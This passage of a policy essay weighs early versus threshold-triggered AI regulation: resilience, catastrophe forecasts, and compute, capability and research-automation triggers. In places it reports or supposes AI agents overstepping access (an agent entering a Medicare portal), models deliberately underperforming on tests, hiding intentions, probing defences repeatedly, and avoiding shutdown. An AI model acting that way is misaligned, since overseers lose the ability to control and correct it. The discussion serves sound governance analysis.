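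Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent, in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is cybersecurity. When worms began to spread across the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, and got better at installing fixes. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found far more flaws than people could. Defenders gained from these tools because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

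They make a similar argument about biological weapons, which an attacker can't make from information alone. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, and these measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

Toner adds a time frame to this approach. She calls the period between an ability's arrival in the best models and its spread to everyone else an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help power companies improve their security or to stockpile protective equipment. She would lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models with new dangerous abilities, so her version of resilience includes some nonproliferation. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and say these controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

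Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation can gain only a few months. This creates a problem for them, because defenders would have only those months to prepare, and few hospitals could overhaul their computer systems that quickly. Much of the work would therefore have to start before the dangerous ability appeared. This is an argument for early action, although the action in this case, spending money on hospital security, restricts nobody's freedom.

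### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor think a measure needs a stronger justification the more of their three marks of an extraordinary intervention it has, but the marks alone don't rule it out. Restrictions based on predicted harm are harder to justify when something less restrictive, such as resilience, could deal with the danger. Restrictions on people who make tools, rather than those who misuse them, can deprive everyone else of the tools' benefits. And a president who acts by emergency order escapes the procedures meant to hold him to account.

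The table applies the three marks to four measures:

| Measure | Acts before demonstrated harm | Burdens people not directly responsible | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report an incident | No | No | No |
| Export controls on chips | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Ban passed by Congress | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licences imposed by emergency order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By this count, export controls are at least as extraordinary as a ban, yet Narayanan and Kapoor call them modest because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports. The marks are more useful for judging whether a measure is legitimate than how burdensome it is.

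Their precedents show what can go wrong. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors into private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released such software. Courts and the executive branch later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

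These cases show that fear of a new technology can produce rules that are far too broad. They are a better guide to restrictions on publishing models, which people can copy like any other file, than to restrictions on training them, which requires a data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a case in which society accepted more government power, when terrorist attacks with dynamite led to wider FBI surveillance. Nuclear nonproliferation is another. It has required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, which they consider an enormous burden, but many people would think it worthwhile.

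They also worry that governments would keep having to create new regimes. Governments didn't have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, but AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses. If each one justified a similar regime, state power over what people may build and publish would permanently expand.

### Risks that may turn out to be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues goals that people didn't intend, a speculative risk. They call a risk speculative if research might show that it is zero, and they think this is true of misalignment because it depends on assumptions about AI that researchers can test. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. By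 contrast, more observation is unlikely to settle the risk of nuclear war, because it depends largely on events that haven't happened yet.

It makes sense to investigate such a risk before paying a lot for protection. This worked for YR4 because astronomers could track it and had seven years before the possible impact. Nobody knows when an AI catastrophe might happen, and companies keep changing the systems that researchers study, so evidence that one generation of AI is safe may not apply to the next.

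Narayanan and Kapoor invoke the liberal principle of justification, under which a government that stops a company from publishing a model should be able to give reasons that don't depend on a controversial belief about superintelligence. They report that many opponents of California's 2024 AI safety bill had no money at stake and thought the state was exceeding its authority.

The same principle can support restrictions. A company that builds a system it may not be able to control puts other people at risk, and those people can reasonably reject the company's belief that the system is safe. The principle helps the skeptics only if developers are free to build AI by default and anyone who wants to limit them must justify it. If the default is that nobody may expose the public to a serious risk without its consent, the developer must justify going ahead.

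*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, argues against using probabilities of catastrophe in policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from observations of small impacts and from physics. Someone forecasting human extinction from AI has neither kind of evidence and must rely on judgement.

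Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

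A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to believe their estimates of rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers without anyone noticing.

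A Metaculus product manager replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because others can check who was right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones, so this answers only part of their objection. A reader of their essay made the more damaging point that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restrictions are "likely to increase" it, as they claim. They put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom because of their principle of justification, not because of anything about forecasting.

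### A worked example

A legislature has to decide even if it refuses to name a probability, so it is useful to see what each decision implies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a special regime would cost society 1 unit. Without it, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would cost 100 units, which is an expected loss of 5. The regime cuts that chance by 40%, to 3%, which reduces the expected loss by 2 units and leaves a net gain of 1 after the cost of the regime.

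Now suppose the regime also adds a 2% chance that somebody abuses the power it concentrates and does 100 units of harm. That adds an expected loss of 2, and the net result becomes a loss of 1. In general,

net gain = (chance × reduction × loss) − cost − (added chance × added loss)

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| Input changed | Net result without added risk | Net result with added risk |
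|---|---|---|
| None | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Chance of catastrophe 12% | +3.8 | +1.8 |
| Chance of catastrophe 3% | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| Chance of catastrophe 0.38% | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Regime cuts the chance by only 10% | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Catastrophe costs 1,000 units | +19.0 | +17.0 |

The 5% figure has some basis in expert opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave human-level AI a 5% chance of leading to an outcome such as human extinction. The other probabilities in the table come from the 2022 tournament. Once the added risk is counted, the regime is worth having only if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 7.5%, which is higher than most of these estimates.

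The two sides also disagree about the other inputs. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that rivals can catch up within months, the regime might reduce the danger by far less than 40%. Miotti would expect a larger reduction because he thinks governments can control the chip supply.

Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could value the loss from extinction at millions of units, which would justify almost any regime, however unlikely the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God even if he is very unlikely to exist. Skeptics can use the same reasoning, though, because a permanent tyranny could also ruin the lives of everyone born after it.

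The 2% chance of abuse is at least as speculative as the 5% chance of catastrophe. A skeptic who considers catastrophe forecasts worthless can't use a precise forecast of tyranny to argue against the regime. The 5% starting point is also unclear. It is supposed to be the chance of catastrophe without a special regime, but even then companies would try to make their AI controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions.

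### Whose attention and whose advantage

Some critics think that talk of superintelligence does harm even if it never leads to a special regime. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy 2023), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that policymakers could in theory deal with both present and future risks but in practice have limited time and political capital. Its example is the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023, which applied only to models more powerful than any that existed. Sam Altman likewise told Congress that the licensing scheme he wanted was "not for what these models are capable of today".

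O'Shaughnessy adds that licences for training advanced AI would favour large companies, because small firms and open-source projects would struggle to get them. He also fears that treating AI as a security problem moves decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little say.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema, James O'Sullivan calls the predictions a "strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe make themselves seem indispensable, attract investment and avoid questions about issues like the surveillance of warehouse workers. As evidence that profit comes first, he cites OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which failed after Microsoft and most of the staff sided with him. The episode shows how weak the company's internal checks were, but the warnings could still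 be true. Some of the people who give them have no such interest, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google so that he could criticise the industry freely.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms, its benefits or nothing. The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which remained higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. In one experiment, those who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such effect in a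 larger experiment.

The experiments are good evidence of people's opinions immediately after they read a headline, but they didn't measure what lawmakers do with their time, which is the subject of O'Shaughnessy's claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks at lawmakers' decisions and finds little sign of distraction. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the answer, but the governor's decisions are on the public record.

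Both sides cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues point out that it dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan replies, in effect, that it reserved its strictest requirements for the largest models. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows what the order would have contained if nobody had worried about superintelligence. The philosopher Huw Price asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. The incidents of 2026 make the two harder to separate, because OpenAI's agents caused harm in the course of developing more advanced AI.

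The argument about company power depends on how the rules are written. A licence that exempts today's products suits the companies that sell them. Those companies would have little reason to want the Sanders and Casar bill, with its "corporate death penalty".

### The case for starting early

Those who want early rules stress that some losses are permanent. A government can correct a bad law on hiring software after the law has harmed people, but nobody could correct a mistake that led to human extinction. Swoboda and colleagues say that if superintelligence threatens humanity's existence, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

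Permanence alone doesn't justify acting now, because a government might still be able to wait for a warning. The earlier example can show how much the option of waiting matters. Suppose, ignoring the risk of abused power, that the danger is speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, with a 5% chance of being real. If it is real, catastrophe is certain without the regime and 60% likely with it.

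- Acting now costs 1 unit and leaves an expected loss of 3, for a total of 4.
- Waiting for a warning that always comes in time costs about 3, because society builds the regime only if the danger is real.
- Waiting for a warning that never comes in time costs 5.

If *w* is the chance that the warning comes early enough, the expected cost of waiting is 5 − 1.95*w*. Waiting is better than acting now if *w* is above about 51%. A skeptic can therefore accept that the danger might be real and still prefer to wait, but only if they think a timely warning is more likely than not.

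The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. If that forecast is right, a government that waits for clear evidence of a loop could easily be too late, because new AI laws have taken a year or more and the IAEA took more than three years to set up. Yoshua Bengio told New Humanist that the world had decades to respond to climate change but has no guarantee of as much time with AI.

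Derek Thompson adds that the warning may never come, because new AI models have abilities that even their developers didn't foresee. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, this is one of his main reasons for considering AI abnormal. Thompson writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that unpredictable social effects are typical of powerful technologies, including cars and social media. They also point out that forecasters err in both directions. "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted didn't happen.

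That answers only part of Thompson's point. Social effects emerge as millions of people use a product, usually over years, so a government has some time to respond. But an unexpected hacking ability exists as soon as the developer finishes training the model. Good testing might find it before release, but testers are most likely to find the abilities they look for.

Early preparation needn't involve restrictions. TyN Magazine's *Policy makers should plan for superintelligent AI, even if it never happens* recommends regular surveys of progress, mandatory reports when developers reach agreed benchmarks, and laboratories that check developers' claims. A Hoover Institution paper on defending against hostile AI takes no position on whether AGI is near, because the history of technology is full of surprises. Narayanan and Kapoor support much of this preparation, so the dispute is over whether to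 restrict developers before there is evidence of harm.

Waiting can also lead to worse restrictions later. An article in Lawfare warns that a government review with unknown standards and uncertain legal authority is unlikely to make AI reliably safer, and that officials could end up rewarding companies for good relations with the government. Rules written in an emergency are especially likely to have these faults. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures. A skeptic who wants to avoid emergency powers therefore has reason to want governments to act early.

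### Would resilience work against an AI that adapts?

The cybersecurity precedent involves human attackers with limited time and fixed tools. An advanced AI might study a defence, look for a way round it and try again. Toner excludes this case from her argument. She says people have long experience of dangerous tools being misused but none of machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against such machines.

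Suppose three layers of defence each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently. One attack in a thousand gets through all three, so an AI that makes a thousand separate attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Its chances are higher if it learns from its failures or if the layers share a weakness. Defenders can learn too, if they survive the first successful attack and notice the attempts, but OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its own agent had entered the Medicare portal.

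Narayanan and Kapoor treat even an AI that hides its intentions as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals and test it repeatedly, and advances in AI improve the ability to detect deception as well as the ability to deceive. Many other defences, such as financial controls, would stay in place even if a developer's tests failed.

Defenders could also use AI that reacts as fast as the attacker. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) proposes AI that learns what normal activity looks like and contains threats before people notice them. This would give the defensive AI wide access and the authority to act alone. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against giving AI more autonomy and access in the name of safety, because that kind of power could make it dangerous.

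Others have argued that people would have several chances to stop a superintelligence, by refusing to build it, denying it weapons or switching it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the chances that come after it exists are unreliable, because it would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion and would probably find ways to get resources and avoid being switched off. If they are right, the best time to intervene is when deciding whether to build it, which supports early rules.

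This argument shares a weakness with the skeptics' claim that people using AI can always match it. Defining a superintelligence as better than people at everything already assumes that it can defeat any defence. A real system might be brilliant at writing code but mediocre at deceiving auditors, and resilience could work well against it. How well resilience works depends on whether people could still respond after the system's first serious success, and nobody can test that safely.

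### Can legislators undo early rules?

Acting early would do much less harm if governments could easily repeal mistaken rules. Encryption is an encouraging example, since governments eventually lifted the restrictions on it. But FBI surveillance continued long after the dynamite attacks that helped to expand it.

The New Humanist article says that laws driven by fear of superintelligence should be limited and reversible, and criticises the EU's AI Act on this point. The Act requires periodic reviews but has no firm sunset clauses, which would end a rule automatically unless legislators renewed it. The EU has already postponed some of the Act's duties, so legislators can reverse rules without such clauses, but someone has to organise a majority to do so.

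A sunset clause suits a speculative risk because it requires legislators to re-examine the evidence. It does less to prevent the concentration of power that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. By the time a licensing law came up for renewal, the licensed companies would have several years' advantage over their competitors and a strong reason to lobby for renewal. Letting the law expire wouldn't restore the competition lost because other firms had closed or never started.

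Some decisions not to regulate are even harder to reverse. Once a developer has published an open model, nobody can recall every copy. A two-year delay might slow useful research, but the developer could still publish the model afterward.

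## Rules that take effect at a measured threshold

A legislature can restrict AI now, wait for evidence, or pass strict rules that take effect only when a trigger is met, meaning that some measurement crosses a set level. Until then, developers work under the ordinary rules. Once the trigger is met, the law is already in place, so the response can begin within days instead of the year or more that new AI laws have taken.

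A trigger can fail in two ways, by not going off when the danger is real or by going off when it isn't. In the invented example of acting now or waiting, acting at once cost 4 units and waiting cost 5 − 1.95*w*, where *w* is the chance that a warning comes in time. That left out false alarms, each of which would cost 1 unit, the price of the regime. If *f* is the chance of a false alarm in the 95% of cases where the danger isn't real,

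expected cost = 5 − 1.95*w* + 0.95*f*

With *w* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.5, the loss is about 3.7, lower than from acting at once. With *w* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.3, it is about 4.1, slightly higher than from acting at once. A ready-made rule is therefore worth having only if the trigger is fairly good. In this example, reliability in real emergencies matters about twice as much as avoiding false alarms.

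### A legal definition of superintelligence

The most direct trigger for such rules is a legal definition. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics. The AI can operate autonomously "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments". It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". It could also modify itself "in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which would pose unprecedented risks to humanity. An AI also counts if somebody could easily modify it to have all three.

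The second characteristic is close to the usual definition of AGI, because it only requires a system to match people. The third makes the definition narrower and is very hard to test. It depends on a system's safeguards as well as its abilities. An AI that far surpassed every scientist wouldn't legally be a superintelligence if its developer convinced officials that it could never escape oversight.

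Hawley and Blumenthal avoid most of these problems because their bill attaches few consequences to the definition. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme and help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence. If that seemed likely, the department would draw up options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. Developers' duties depend on computing power instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, praises the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), mainly for creating an institution that could keep track of a fast-changing field.

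Sanders and Casar's bill attaches prison sentences to a looser definition of superintelligence. It would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test requires neither autonomy nor self-modification, and a broad range of tasks may be far fewer than most tasks. A prosecutor could argue that existing models already meet this test because they write, translate, program and do mathematics at least as well as many people, while a defence lawyer could list the things they still do badly. A court would have to decide which people to compare the models with, and whether those people could use AI.

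Definitions based on human performance don't become obsolete as software improves, because they don't depend on any particular technique. Their weakness is that nobody could say with confidence on which day a system met them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists the accord's four layers of control. Companies would monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for overseeing this work.

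The analysis includes no definition of superintelligence from the accord. The commitments don't depend on one, because they apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", whether or not those models surpass people at any task.

An executive order that Trump signed the same day gives "super intelligence", for now, the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, so a program that recommends films could qualify. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition, but it didn't say whether he had to publish it. Only Congress can put a new definition into law.

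The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that Trump wants the Securities and Exchange Commission to require the term. A listed company might then have to tell investors that software as ordinary as a spam filter uses super intelligence. In that case, any statute triggered by superintelligence would have to define the word.

The accord sets no threshold at which its rules take effect, and it has few means of enforcement. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it isn't legally binding, sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, the government would do the testing, and a developer that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day.

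The accord's one strength is that its controls apply during training, so they cover models that a company hasn't released. It might also gain some legal force. Arnold & Porter note that regulators could treat a broken public commitment as a deceptive practice, and that the accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

### Training compute

The duties in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill apply to the developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 calculations. California's SB 53 uses the same figure, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk.

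Developers can work out this number before they start:

training compute = chips × calculations per second per chip × seconds

For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second would reach 10^26 calculations in 29 days. The company counts the calculations, but a regulator can check the total against chip purchases, electricity use and cloud providers' records. The calculation count is the only one of the four triggers that can be reached before a dangerous system exists.

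Kwon and Casper's reading that the bill would be enforced only on release seems too narrow. A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to begin a training run, and it can be fined daily for refusing the testing programme as well as for deploying without it. The company could still argue that a model it kept for its own research wasn't "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the bill requires.

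Software progress is a bigger problem. Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought cites an estimate that training efficiency for language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. The table shows how much compute it would later take to match a model trained with exactly 10^26 calculations.

| Efficiency doubles every | Compute needed two years later |
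|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 |

In every row, the later model would escape the rule despite being just as capable. In a fast software feedback loop, this could happen within months. Six doublings, which take about half a year in the simple model with r = 2, would bring the requirement down to 1.6 × 10^24. If that happens, Eth and Davidson expect measures based on computing power to go out of date quickly for the leading developers.

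A compute threshold can also apply to the wrong companies. As chips get cheaper, more firms will cross 10^26 operations with models that are far less capable than the best. The threshold also doesn't account for what an owner does after training, such as running a thousand copies at once.

An agency could keep adjusting the threshold. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, however, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. That would bring back the delay a trigger is supposed to remove. Alternatively, a law could set what Toner calls a frontier target, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. This threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, but it would still miss a newcomer whose training method needed far less compute.

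### Tested capability

A law could instead refer to what a system can do, such as break into a well-defended network without help. Companies have used such thresholds for some time. At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), they promised to set limits for severe risks, explain how they had chosen them and monitor how close their models came. Governments were to have input "as appropriate", but the companies still mostly set the limits and measured the models themselves. Anthropic's reliance on a survey of 16 employees shows how weak the evidence can be when a developer judges its own model.

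Officials could run the tests themselves. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for classified benchmarks, and the Hawley–Blumenthal programme would also offer classified testing. The federal framework for reviewing frontier models is confidential, and in September advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

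If the test is secret, a developer can't train a model to pass it. But if the threshold is also secret, a company can't tell whether its next model will trigger stricter rules, and the public can't tell whether officials have made an exception for a favoured firm. The government could avoid these problems by publishing the threshold and what the test covers while keeping the questions secret, as exam boards usually do.

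Small tests give unreliable results. Suppose a rule takes effect when a model completes at least half of 20 hacking tasks. A model with a true success rate of 40% would trigger the rule by chance about 24% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail to trigger it about 13% of the time. With 200 tasks, each error would happen less than 1% of the time. But the tasks that matter most are long and difficult, and METR found that testers struggle to produce many of them.

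A model might also underperform on purpose. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists hiding "true capabilities" as a form of scheming that its programme should look for. Even an accurate result can go out of date without a new training run. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement after training, such as a better way of prompting a model or giving it tools, was often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute in some areas, and occasionally a hundredfold one. A rule based on capability would therefore have to require new tests after important changes, and somebody would have to decide which changes were important.

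False alarms are likely if the definition is too broad. In the same bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, which every chatbot sometimes does. The bill uses the phrase only to specify what data officials should collect, and it would work badly as a trigger for stricter rules.

Software progress undermines capability thresholds much less than compute thresholds. If a model can break into a power company, it doesn't matter how few chips it took to train. But a capability test stops being useful once the best models reach the top of its range, as Mythos Preview did with METR's.

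### How much of the research AI does

A fourth kind of trigger measures the automation of AI research, which drives the software feedback loop. The AI companies hold nearly all the data. Anthropic's figures for 2026, which are mostly self-reported, show how much a rule's exact wording affects whether it takes effect. The triggers in the table are hypothetical.

| Possible trigger | Latest figure | Set off? |
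|---|---|---|
| AI writes half of merged code | More than 80% (May) | Yes |
| AI succeeds in 75% of open-ended coding sessions | 76% (May) | Barely |
| AI leads 25% of research and development | 26% (August) | Barely |
| AI leads 50% of it | 26% (August) | No |
| AI does any of it with no human involved | 0% (August) | No |
| Models improve 1.5 times as fast as before | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Probably |
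| Models improve twice as fast | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Unclear |
| Models improve three times as fast | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | No |

Anthropic measured the success rate in open-ended coding sessions by having another copy of Claude judge whether each session had gone well. The rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, so a regulator who checked twice a year could have seen 26% at one check and 76% at the next.

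The trigger based on code went off first, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop was still too weak to sustain itself at that point. A law that stopped all training then would have had most of the drawbacks of a ban, in response to something that many software companies do. The trigger that requires research without any human involvement could go off too late, because the jump in speed from full automation might already have begun.

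Nobody can say how much notice a threshold of 50% led by AI would give. If the share grew in a straight line through Anthropic's figures for February and August, it would reach half in about February 2027. If it instead kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have passed half by the end of September 2026, about five months earlier.

Measuring also takes time. METR published its report on Anthropic 85 days after it began the examination. In the simple model with r = 2, software efficiency would double once in that time and get more than halfway to doubling again. A regulator with permanent access could work faster than an outside group on its first visit.

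Companies could also lower AI's measured share of research without giving it less of the work. If stricter rules applied once AI led half the research, a company could have a person approve each step and record the work as human-led, even if that person never rejected anything. A trigger based on the pace of improvement would be harder to avoid this way because it depends on results. It would also stay useful once AI did all the research, when the share would remain at 100% no matter how fast progress was.

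### Limiting the pace of self-improvement

Some proposals go further and try to control the speed of the loop. Eth and Davidson recommend monitoring for early signs of an intelligence explosion and putting strong technical safeguards in place before companies automate their research. The monitoring would cover companies' research progress and their most powerful internal systems, so it would include models that product rules miss.

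In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to the first step on its own and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators would shorten the delay in measurement, but they wouldn't slow progress by themselves. Coordination among companies would, but it may need government help because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output.

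Altman and his colleagues suggested one version of such an agreement in 2023, a limit on how much frontier capability could grow each year. Suppose the limit were 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company 20 points behind the leader would break it if it caught up within a year, even without advancing the frontier. The limit would work better if it applied to the gap between a new model and the best existing one, including unreleased models. The limit would also give companies a reason to do badly on the index.

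Another approach is to restrict the computing power that goes into research, which Mark Zuckerberg has asked laboratories to do voluntarily. The effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. Take the laboratory with 900 times its original research labour, and halve the chips it can use for experiments:

| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in research capacity |
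|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 2% |

A limit on chips for experiments works well when a shortage of chips is already holding the loop back. It does almost nothing when chips and labour are good substitutes, which is when a runaway loop is most likely. But automated researchers also run on chips, and a limit that covered those too and halved both inputs would halve research capacity in both cases. A cap on all research computing might therefore prevent a runaway loop where a cap on experiments alone could fail. Inspectors would need to distinguish research from serving customers, which could be hard if the same model does both.

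Another kind of rule stops training by default. After its September incident, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported that month. A safety case would be a more formal version of this condition. The developer would have to argue, with evidence, that the next stage of training was safe enough, and somebody else would have to accept the argument before work continued. The rule wouldn't need a trigger at each stage. It would also reverse the burden of proof that Narayanan and Kapoor defend. But it would be slow. If each review took a month and a company built four generations of models a year, the company would spend a third of the year waiting.

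Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, wants to control what AI systems may do and know, however capable they are. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, he simulated software agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. In a purely digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps required slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. Waiting for permission takes up a larger share of a fast agent's time, so the same checkpoint slows it more. But the simulated agent cannot forge the authorisation or persuade an official to skip it, and people who fear superintelligence worry most about those abilities.

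### Agreement between the two camps

Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed on more in their 2025 joint essay, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, than their other writing would suggest. They expected AI to remain a normal technology until somebody built what they called strong AGI, which they agreed would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. They considered alignment unsolved and thought AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems.

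They supported transparency, auditing and reporting, and wanted governments to get better at tracking the AI industry. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

Both camps can support collecting the data that a trigger requires, and skeptics who think an intelligence explosion very unlikely should expect a well-designed trigger to impose little burden, since it would probably never go off. But the camps would still disagree about where to set the threshold. The same skeptics would object to a rule that took effect when AI wrote most of a company's code, while the AI Futures Project would have good reason to worry about one that applied only once AI did research with no human involvement. The joint essay is also no evidence that they would agree on what should happen after the threshold is reached, particularly if that were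 a compulsory halt.

### Separate regime or higher tier?

Many ordinary regulators have stricter rules for larger risks. Banking supervisors, for example, demand more capital from the biggest banks without treating them as a different kind of institution. The EU's AI Act similarly gives every provider of general-purpose models some duties, and it also requires those whose models pose systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

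A trigger based on compute, capability or automated research can work in the same way. A regulator that already oversees developers, knows their staff and receives their reports gains extra powers when the threshold is crossed. This requires no definition of superintelligence, and the stricter rules would also cover systems well short of it. By the definitions used so far, this is ordinary regulation with a higher tier. A rule that applied only to superintelligence and gave a new agency the power to destroy such a system would be a separate regime, even if it went unused for years.

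The distinction becomes less clear as the powers in the top tier grow. A rule that requires a company to admit inspectors once AI leads half of its research resembles what nuclear and drug regulators already do. A rule that requires the company to stop training until the regulator is satisfied is a conditional ban on further progress, whichever agency enforces it. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, both rules act before anyone has demonstrated harm, though both can go through normal lawmaking. An unnecessary inspection does little harm, so the threshold for inspections can be low. A halt needs a much higher threshold, or confirmation from a second kind of measurement.

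The rule also needs a way to end. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A tier tied to the pace of progress could end sooner if the pace fell. But if the entry and exit levels were the same, a company close to the threshold could move in and out of the stricter rules with every new estimate. A legislature could avoid this by setting the exit level lower. For instance, the stricter tier could start when models improve at twice the old pace and end only after a year below 1.5 times that old pace.
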